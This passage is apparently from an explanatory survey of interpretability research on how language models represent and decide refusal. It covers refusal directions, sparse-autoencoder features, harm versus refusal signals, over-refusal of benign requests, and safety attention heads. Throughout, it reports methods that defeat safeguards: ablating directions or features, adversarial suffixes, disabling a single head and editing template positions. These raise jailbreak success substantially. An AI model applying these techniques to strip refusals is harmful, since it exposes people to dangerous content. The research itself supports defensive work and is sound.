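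### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that point in the model, but it can change that component from the next layer on. Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 1), and an MLP neuron adds twice the first number to the second when the first is positive. The result is (3, 7). If we ablate the first number beforehand, the neuron adds nothing and the result is (0, 1). Ablating the first direction has reduced the component along the second from 7 to 1, even though the two are perpendicular.

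Perpendicular directions can also affect each other in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, so the two directions may be stages of one mechanism.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ have representational independence if, at every layer $l$, ablating one does not change how strongly the activations express the other:

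$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ ablated throughout. Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition and searched again, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the directions already found. They found several, and removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction, although each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not give the same improvement, so the independent directions seem to contribute separately.

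It is less certain how separate the directions are. The penalty applied only at the last token of harmful requests, so the directions could still interact elsewhere. The search also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which the researchers had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

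A direction found by optimisation might also be one that no real input affects. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore affect that direction, but this doesn't show whether the direction varies in ordinary use, because the suffixes were optimised specifically to suppress it.

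### Different reasons to decline

Models also decline some harmless requests. Joad and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some sets concerned crime, hate speech or unqualified professional advice. Others contained questions that lacked essential information, tasks a text model cannot do, or questions that treated the model as a person.

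In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions from different samples of the same kind of request had cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. Directions from different kinds of request typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for inability and missing information.

Cosine similarities near 0.5 are weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than they seem, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. If $a$, $b$ and $n$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, then $a - n$ and $b - n$ have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even though the similarity between $a$ and $b$ is 0. The effects of editing the model are better evidence of whether the directions share a signal.

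When Joad and colleagues added the directions to Gemma at full strength, each of the 11 made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of the benign ones. Differences between directions are easier to see at lower strengths, where the model doesn't refuse nearly everything. In a separate sweep, the crime direction produced refusals to 98% of the requests that should be declined and 66% of the benign ones. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to produce almost the same rates, 100% and 66%. The two directions differ in potency, but they seem to cause a similar rate of needless refusals for a given rate of needed ones.

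The directions differ more in the reason the model gives for refusing. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the "person" direction made it reply that it was an AI without feelings or the ability to act in the world. Steering it along the direction derived from incomplete questions made it reply that it couldn't understand. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 replies per direction by type. The table gives the most common type and its share for four of the directions.

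| Requests that gave the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Exceed the model's abilities | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Help with crime | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |

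The pattern is clear in Gemma but inconsistent in the other two. The models would have refused all the test requests anyway, so the experiment shows that a direction can change the explanation for a refusal.

Results were less uniform for ablation than for addition. On a mixed pool of requests from all 11 sets, removing the direction from any one set stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's, and between 1% and 74% of Qwen's. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the sets stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Geometry explains some of this difference. If 11 directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each. Removing the average therefore takes out 55% of the signal along each direction, compared with 25% when one of the other directions is removed.

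Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals in a separate test. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the main safety direction stopped only 2% of Gemma's refusals in the mixed pool, since about 65% of that pool concerned safety and content policy. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the broad finding that the mixed direction works better.

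### Matched prompts and weighted averages

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for withholding an answer: harm, ambiguity and missing knowledge. They built pairs of prompts from shared sentence templates. For ambiguity, for example, one prompt asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other specified the 2006 film. For missing knowledge they replaced a real name with a fictional one, and for harm they replaced a harmful action and its object with harmless ones. They used 64 pairs for each reason and worked mainly with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode.

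Adding each direction in the middle layers generally made the model withhold answers more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors had neither effect. The most effective directions had cosine similarities of only 0.19 (knowledge and harm), 0.16 (ambiguity and knowledge) and 0.09 (ambiguity and harm), yet changing one kind of abstention often changed another. For example, the model had expressed doubt about who played a film character who doesn't exist, but subtracting the harm direction made it name an invented actress. The ambiguity direction, however, affected abstention for missing knowledge but not for harm.

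Itai and colleagues attribute these effects to a component that the directions share. Some overlap is plausible, because two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional space would usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. However, chance similarities could be larger than that, because activations do not spread evenly through the space. The overlap also may not explain the whole effect, since Wollschläger and colleagues showed that later layers can link even perpendicular directions.

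The template pairs also gave stronger control than directions computed from unrelated datasets, which the original method used. That comparison somewhat favours the new method, since the test prompts came from the same templates. The result also doesn't contradict the failure with topic-matched prompts that Young cites, because the template pairs match in form but differ in topic, with lock-picking in one prompt and meal-planning in the other.

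Even among harmful requests, an equally weighted average may be a poor summary. Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) note in *WRDO* that prompts about disinformation, malware and privacy may not produce the same direction, and they found that weighting prompts unequally gave stronger control.

### Splitting refusal into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers call these directions features. Many respond to a recognisable pattern in text, which can make them easier to interpret than a single average direction.

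*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used such features to change refusals in the small model Phi-3 Mini. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few features were enough to change refusals, but that fixing their values could reduce the model's general performance. According to Joad and colleagues, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found separate sets of features for harm and for refusal.

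Joad and colleagues used features to investigate why their 11 directions had such similar effects. For each set of requests, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered benign ones. Depending on the layer, the 11 top-1,000 lists had between 878 and 893 features in common. The remaining features often matched a particular topic or style of refusal. This fits the idea of a shared core with specialised additions, but few features are active at one token position, so many of the 1,000 may have been barely active in any of the sets. Those features could appear in all 11 lists for reasons unrelated to refusal.

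Prakash and colleagues tested which features refusal depends on in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then discarded those whose removal hardly changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I". Removing the remaining features jailbroke Llama on 70% of 861 harmful requests and Gemma on 33%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features jailbroke Llama on no requests and Gemma on five. Across all requests, they found 110 of these critical features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

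Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed critical. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, jailbroken requests fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, although removing inactive features should make no difference. They conclude that dormant features switch on when the active ones are gone and maintain the refusal, a kind of compensation that earlier work had named the hydra effect. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features they examined became active after the edit, which supports this explanation.

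However, about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. That position comes before the user's request, so the features there cannot be a second detector checking the request for harm. They may be a general reaction to the edit, but they can still influence what follows. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features to high values in Gemma, the model described meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher values, refused to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only garbled text that repeated "no".

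Feature labels are weak evidence of what the parts of refusal represent. Automatic descriptions linked most of the critical features to programming and punctuation. Human annotators' labels matched the harm categories suggested by the activations only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. The counts of 110 and 2,538 therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as the model.

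### How far the accounts conflict

A single direction can control refusal even when several signals contribute to it. Suppose a harmful request creates three perpendicular signals of strength 3, 2 and 2, and a later layer triggers a refusal when their sum exceeds 5.5. The total is 7, so removing any one signal prevents the refusal, and adding enough of any one causes a refusal on a harmless request. All three directions would therefore pass Arditi and colleagues' tests. But the later layer responds only to the sum, which is proportional to the projection onto the diagonal (1, 1, 1). If another request produced signals of 6, 5 and 5, removing one would not prevent the refusal, but removing the component along the diagonal would. This could be why each independent direction succeeds on only some requests.

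On this reading, the cones and the category-specific directions show that refusal has more than one representation, but they don't rule out that one direction can control it. The affine account is compatible with both points because it concerns the value a component should be set to, not the number of directions.

Whether all refusals pass through a common signal is still disputed. The success of the mixed direction suggests that they do. The evidence against this is that Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, and that Llama-2, under its default system prompt, kept refusing after Arditi and colleagues had removed its refusal direction. A useful next test would be to measure activity along the independent directions while an unedited model processes ordinary requests. If the activity differs between requests the model refuses and similar ones it answers, the model probably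 uses those directions. Otherwise, the search may have found directions that can disrupt refusal but play little part in producing it.

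## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues' tests could not show whether their direction represents a judgement that a request is harmful or a decision to refuse it. To tell the two apart, researchers need requests that the model gets wrong, either harmful ones it answers or harmless ones it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B and compared the residual stream at two token positions.

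### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

The first position is the last token of the user's request. The second is the last post-instruction token, where Arditi and colleagues usually found their refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because deleting the post-instruction tokens weakened refusal. On harmful requests from AdvBench, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. They infer that the models may not form a refusal signal until reaching these tokens. The figures support a weaker claim, since all three models still refused most requests without the tokens. Part of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, because deleting the tokens leaves nothing to mark the end of the user's turn.

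The main experiment asks what the activations at each position have in common. At every layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_H$) and of harmless requests that it accepted ($\mu_A$). They then scored other requests by which average their activation $x$ resembled more:

$$s = \cos(x, \mu_H) - \cos(x, \mu_A)$$

A positive score means that the request looks more like a harmful request that was refused. The informative scores are those for requests that the models wrongly refused or accepted. The harmless requests that they refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions containing words such as "kill" and "strangle". To find enough harmful requests that the models accepted, the researchers added SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request.

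At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and refused harmless requests mostly had negative scores, so the activations were grouped by harmfulness. At the last post-instruction token, the pattern reversed and the activations were grouped by whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

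Individual requests fit this pattern less consistently than the averages do. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the score at the request's last token over all layers and labels the request harmful if the result is above zero. It correctly labelled 100% of the harmless requests that Llama-2 had refused, 78.5% of those that Llama-3 had refused and 91.6% of those that Qwen2 had refused. For harmful requests that the models had accepted, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. A different threshold might do better, but many of the missed harmful requests in Llama-3 and Qwen2 may be ones that the model did not represent as harmful.

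The choice of prompts may also have affected the result. AdvBench requests are commands, mostly without final punctuation, while XSTest consists of questions. A refused XSTest question might resemble the harmless average partly because that average includes accepted XSTest questions, which also end in a question mark. This problem affects the second position less, because every prompt ends with the same template token.

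### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, both as differences in means:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{request end}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{request end}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{prompt end}}_{\text{accepted}}$$

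The harmful and the refused examples came mainly from the same requests, so the two directions differ mostly in the position where they were read. Adding either direction to harmless requests caused refusals. At its best layer in Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama-2 and Qwen2.

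Since both directions cause refusal, ordinary requests cannot show what each represents. The reply-inversion task changes which word goes with harm:

1. The researchers put a request into a template that states what the user wants, then asks whether the prompt could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without any edit, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word, and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal.
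3. The researchers add or subtract one of the two directions while the model processes the request.
4. They check whether the answer changes.

| Request | Unedited answer | Edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add | Shifts to "Certainly" | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract | Shifts to "No" | Stays "Certainly" |

The two directions carry different signals, because they change the model's answer differently. When the model is asked whether a harmless request is harmful, adding the harmfulness direction makes it say yes. Without that question, the same edit makes it refuse the request. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activation directly and kept the prompt the same.

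The right-hand column of the table is not enough evidence on its own, because a direction with no influence on this task would also leave the answers unchanged. But subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to turn "No" into "Certainly". Subtracting a harm signal should have left the "No" in place, because it would have made those requests look even safer. The refusal direction therefore does affect the answer, apparently by making a negative word more or less likely. It may represent something broader than refusal, such as the difference between saying no and saying yes. Zhao and colleagues show these results for Qwen2 and report similar ones for the other models and other wordings of the question.

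The harmfulness direction behaves like the sensor in the earlier smoke alarm comparison, and the refusal direction like the wire to the siren. An experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) supports this distinction by removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on judging moral scenarios hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75).

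### Decisions that rest on the template

If the harm signal forms at the request and the refusal signal mostly later, the template tokens should matter more to the decision than their fixed content suggests. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, using six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same token length, so length could not affect the comparison. For each attention head, they measured how much weight the final position gave to the request and to the template. On harmful requests, attention shifted from the request towards the template.

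Leong and colleagues then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful run, one region at a time. Patching the template region made compliance more likely than patching the request did. Editing only the template positions, without changing the text of the request, also got models to comply with harmful requests. The researchers regard this reliance on a few fixed positions as a weakness, because an attack only needs to disturb the information gathered there.

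The template's larger effect is partly expected, because the region includes the position that produces the reply. In the same study, Leong and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) at template positions and found that some could detect harmful content in the model's own replies. A probe that detected only an impending refusal should fail on those replies, because a model writing harmful content isn't refusing. Some information about harm therefore seems to reach the template tokens along with the refusal signal, rather than each being confined to its own position.

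### Refusing without harm and answering despite it

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Llama-3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options (a trading strategy) and how to "sever" one's employment. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness scores were low for most such requests, which suggests that the wording triggered a refusal even though the model did not represent the request as harmful.

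Emotional language can have a similar effect. *EmoRSS* added a first-person statement of feeling to the start of 512 requests from four safety collections, without changing the task. Llama-3.1 8B then refused 21.4% of harmless requests, up from 17.2%, and activations moved towards refusal in both Llama and Qwen3-8B. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

A single refusal direction explains little of this increase. Reversing the emotional shift along that direction left Llama's refusal rate at 21.4%, while reversing it in a wider subspace of sparse-autoencoder features lowered the rate to 18.8%. In Qwen3-8B, steering along the refusal direction changed the share of full replies that were refusals no more than steering along a random direction did. The study did not track a separate harmfulness signal, so it cannot rule out that the models treated distress as a sign of risk.

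The multiple-choice format makes models less likely to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* took WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed the answer options to make open-ended versions. Llama-3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, even those whose open-ended version it refused more than half the time. It answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones whose open-ended version it never refused.

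The model's activations on open-ended questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03 and a harmful reference set about 0.34. In the open-ended format, the probability that the response would begin with a refusal word rose gradually from around layer 11. With answer options, the model's prediction settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal word stayed low. The instruction to reply with a letter suppressed refusal.

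To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. The two therefore compete somewhat, but these heads account for a small part of the missing refusals, and the evidence from Qwen3-8B was weaker. Because the study measured only the refusal direction, it doesn't show whether the model detects the hazard in an exam question without acting on it or whether the exam format prevents detection.

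When someone discloses suicidal thoughts to a model, a refusal can itself cause harm because the person is seeking support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The directions still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1 8B, depending on the dataset.

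Goel and colleagues then removed the direction while the models answered Reddit posts. The sample had a high share of posts that each model had refused. A language model judged the replies for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The "guided" column shows replies from models given labels describing the post and instructions that clinicians helped to write.

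| Model | Measure | Unedited | Direction removed | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Refused or did not engage | 35.3% | 18.6% | 1.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | At least one fault | 44.7% | 71.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Refused or did not engage | 34.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | At least one fault | 48.2% | 71.9% | 2.8% |

Removing the direction made both models engage more, but their replies got worse. Both models also named the risk of suicide less often. For Llama, the share of replies that did so fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. The direction may carry some recognition of risk, but models often name the risk as their reason for refusing, so removing refusals would lower the figure anyway. Goel and colleagues note that their results don't establish that the models mistake disclosures for harmful requests. Measuring the harmfulness direction on the same posts would help settle whether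 they do.

### How separate the two directions are

Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2. For comparison, the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.57 with the activations of refused requests and −0.14 with those of accepted requests. Other researchers have found the harmfulness and refusal directions strongly aligned, with similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 in five models.

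These figures can conflict even if the underlying signals are the same everywhere. Suppose the harm and refusal signals are perpendicular, and refused harmful prompts differ from accepted harmless ones by 3 units of harm and 1 of refusal at the end of the request, and by 1 unit of harm and 3 of refusal at the end of the prompt. The two difference-in-means directions are then (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their cosine similarity is 6/10 = 0.6, although the similarity between the harm and refusal signals is 0. A high figure may therefore arise because the prompt sets differ in both harm and refusal.

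A low figure can mislead too. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions carry most of the variation in activations at the token where the model commits to a reply. The effective number was between 8 and 15 in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text in the three models where this was also measured. A direction from such a narrow space tends to be nearly perpendicular to a direction from elsewhere, whatever the two represent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the architecture itself makes low overlap between content and decision more likely.

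How distinct the two directions are also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1 8B from the same 600 prompts. The directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Chua and colleagues also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies, to test whether recognition of harm persists once a jailbreak has got past refusal. These directions were also nearly perpendicular at layer 27, and a difference in position cannot explain the gap because both came from the same tokens. This is better evidence for a real distinction, although the separation was clearest at layer 27. In the closely related Llama-3 8B, Zhao and colleagues' edits worked best at layers 9 and 11, near the depth where the directions overlap most. Much of the separation may therefore develop after the model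 has largely settled whether to refuse.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined attacks that spread a harmful request over a conversation. It compared harmfulness directions with directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones, found weak overlap, and described the representations as partially distinct. This tests only indirectly whether harmfulness and refusal are separate, because whether an attack succeeds is not quite the same as whether the model refuses.

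The refusal direction depends on the choice of prompts, even at a fixed position. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared several directions with a reference direction computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The difference between refused and answered requests had a similarity of 0.68 with the reference when all the requests were harmful, but only 0.39 when all were benign. The two figures should be close if every refusal added the same signal. Refusals of benign requests may instead arise for several reasons, which would also explain why their direction was less stable.

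A decisive test would use requests in all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered, matched for topic and final word, and read the model's activations at the same layer and position. Researchers could then find a harm direction by comparing requests with the same outcome, and a refusal direction by comparing equally harmful requests. After editing each direction, they would measure both whether the model refuses and whether it judges the request harmful. If the signals are separate, editing the refusal direction should not change the judgement. Editing the harm direction could still change whether the model refuses, because that decision normally depends on the judgement.

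In a related test, Reblitz-Richardson examined what the decision to refuse depends on in OLMo-3, using 42 matched pairs of requests. He swapped progressively larger parts of the model's representation of moral content between the two requests in each pair. As the parts grew, the model's moral judgements followed the swapped content more closely, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. In Llama, refusals depended more broadly on moral content, while the Qwen sample was too small to support a conclusion.

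Jailbreak vulnerability also varies between training runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from repeated pretraining runs on the same data. Copies from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between copies from different runs was only 0.81. Attributing the result of the four-way test to the training method would therefore require several pretraining runs of the same model.

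## Which attention heads and neurons produce the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues had set aside the search for a refusal circuit. The refusal direction makes that search easier to resume, because researchers can calculate how much each head and neuron contributes to the direction.

### Crediting a component and testing it

To credit a head, researchers take the vector it adds to the residual stream and project it onto the refusal direction. Chu and colleagues average the result over replies to harmful requests:

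$$c_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, o_{\ell,h} \cdot d_\ell \,\big]$$

$o_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and $d_\ell$ is the refusal direction at that layer. For a neuron, $o$ is its activation multiplied by its fixed output vector. Chu and colleagues compute $d_\ell$ as the average activation during replies to harmful requests minus the average during replies to matched harmless requests. Because it is computed from replies, their direction may also reflect the wording of refusals.

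Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier two-dimensional example. A head that writes (2, 1) adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along this direction. Another head writes (4, −3), a vector more than twice as long, but adds 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If a later neuron responds to the first coordinate by writing along the refusal direction, the second head may still affect refusal more than the first head does.

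A high score also doesn't show that the model needs the component. To test that, researchers zero its output, scale it up or down, replace it with the output from another run, or push it in the opposite direction. These edits can give different results. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that partly scaling a head or biasing its attention had weak and inconsistent effects on whether a model complied with jailbreaks, even for heads whose complete removal clearly changed the compliance rate.

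Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) measures how much the projection onto a refusal direction changes when heads or whole MLP layers are removed, while other studies count refusals. If a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 5, an edit that lowers it from 10 to 6 removes 40% of the signal without changing whether the model refuses.

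### Safety neurons and safety layers

Researchers looked for safety behaviour in neurons, layers and parts of weight matrices before they studied attention heads. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2024) compared neuron activations during generation and then patched them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) summarises two later results. A group led by Yiran Zhao found safety-specific neurons that made up less than 1% of a model's parameters, and Li and colleagues (2025) identified the layers most relevant to safe behaviour.

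In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared their method with earlier ones on Llama-2 7B. They reached an attack success rate of 72% by editing three attention heads, or 0.018% of the parameters. Earlier methods reached 64% by editing neurons that held about 5% of the parameters, and 58% by editing layers that held about 3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method locates safety more precisely, but the parameter count exaggerates the difference, because an edit to one early head changes the input to every later layer.

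### A critical head in Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues find such heads with the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. They run the model on a harmful request, disable one head and measure how much the model's prediction for the next token changes:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_t p_t \,\ln \frac{p_t}{p_t^{(-h)}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the unedited model and $p_t^{(-h)}$ is its probability with head $h$ disabled. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Zhou and colleagues reason that refusals to different harmful requests are very similar, so any large change from the usual prediction probably moves the model towards compliance.

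A high Ships score alone doesn't show that disabling a head makes the model comply. Suppose a model starts its reply with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with an answer with probability 0.1. If disabling one head changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, that head scores 0.79. If disabling another head also lowers refusal to 0.3 but leaves the answer at 0.1 and puts the other 0.6 on gibberish, that head scores 0.99. Ships would therefore rank the head whose loss mostly produces gibberish above the one whose loss mostly produces answers. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also generated full replies and counted only harmful ones as successes.

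For each harmful request, the researchers disabled the head with the highest Ships score, which could differ between requests. This raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 7B and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B. They also used a second version of the score, which measures how much a head changes the model's activations across a whole dataset, to pick a single head for all requests. Disabling that head in Llama-2 had nearly the same effect, raising attack success by 63 percentage points on one collection of requests and 58 on another. When the researchers tested all 1,024 heads one by one, head 26 in layer 2 had the largest effect and most had hardly any.

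Zhou and colleagues disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token it could see, which they call undifferentiated attention. In the three-token example at the start, the weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would all become one third. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a blend of the whole prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also shrank the head's output almost to zero while leaving its attention unchanged. When they chose heads across the dataset, this changed attack success by only −1 to +3 points, even for groups of five. When they chose heads separately for each request, attack success rose by up to 45 points for a group of four, but by only 3 to 7 points for a single head. The ten top-ranked heads under this edit barely overlapped with the top ten under the other edit. They infer that the important heads pick out the harmful content in a prompt, and that flat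 attention prevents this.

The safety heads seem to get much of this ability from pretraining. Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B share a base model, and many of their safety heads are the same. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the Llama-2 chat model's attention weights with those of its base model and kept everything else, it remained nearly as safe as before. Safety training may therefore have mainly changed how the rest of the model uses information that the heads were already collecting.

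### From the harmful word to the refusal

Chu and colleagues divide refusal into three stages, which they call harmful detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads. They identify each stage using 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" in one prompt and "model" in the other.

Detection heads attend to the harmful word. For each head, Chu and colleagues take the attention from the final input token to the position where the prompts differ, and subtract its value in the harmless prompt from its value in the harmful one:

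$$D_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}\Big[A^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,h}(\text{end} \to t) - A^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,h}(\text{end} \to t)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the differing word, and the formula averages over these positions if there are several. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" scores 0.25. The highest-scoring heads lie mostly in the early and middle layers. The score measures only attention from the final token, so it does not detect heads that first move information from "bomb" to a word in between.

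Safety neurons come next. Chu and colleagues select the neurons whose output aligns most with the refusal direction, and say that these neurons strengthen and stabilise the signal that attention has delivered. Refusal heads, found with the same projection score, write along the refusal direction while the model generates its reply.

These labels describe how the researchers selected the components, so they don't establish the order of the stages. To test the order, Chu and colleagues removed growing numbers of detection heads or safety neurons and measured how much the untouched refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. This contribution fell sharply in both cases, more so when they removed neurons, but changed little when they removed random components.

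But removal might also disturb the model more broadly, so Chu and colleagues also used activation patching. They copied only the detection heads' attention output from the harmless run into the harmful one, then did the reverse, and measured how much of the gap between the runs in the refusal heads' contribution each swap closed. If the contribution were 10 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, a forward effect of 30% would lower the 10 to 7, and a backward effect of 60% would raise the 0 to 6.

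| Model | Forward: harmless output into harmful run | Backward: harmful output into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In every model, adding the harmful signal to a harmless run has a larger effect than removing it from a harmful run. The detection heads can evidently start much of the refusal activity, but most of it persists without them, so the refusal heads must also receive information through other routes. Llama-3 hardly shows the forward effect. Chu and colleagues suggest that the path from detection to refusal in that model is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

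The detection heads seem to respond to harm rather than to unusual or difficult text. Chu and colleagues measured how much these heads wrote along the refusal direction for several kinds of input. In Qwen3, the average was 0.276 for harmful requests, 0.082 for harmless requests designed to look harmful, and 0.019 for mathematics problems. Llama-2 and Guanaco showed a similar gap between harmful and harmless inputs.

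The selected refusal heads and neurons also depended little on the choice of prompts. When the researchers repeated the selection on random samples of 80% of the pairs, the overlap between the resulting sets of refusal heads (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) averaged 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model. For safety neurons, it averaged 0.72 to 0.91. The researchers used the same selection rule each time, and another rule might pick out other components.

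### Strengthening the circuit

If these components support refusal, strengthening them should make a model harder to jailbreak. Chu and colleagues permanently increased the output of the detection and refusal heads and, in some models, the output of the safety neurons. They then searched for new adversarial suffixes against each edited model, which is a harder test than reusing suffixes found on the original model.

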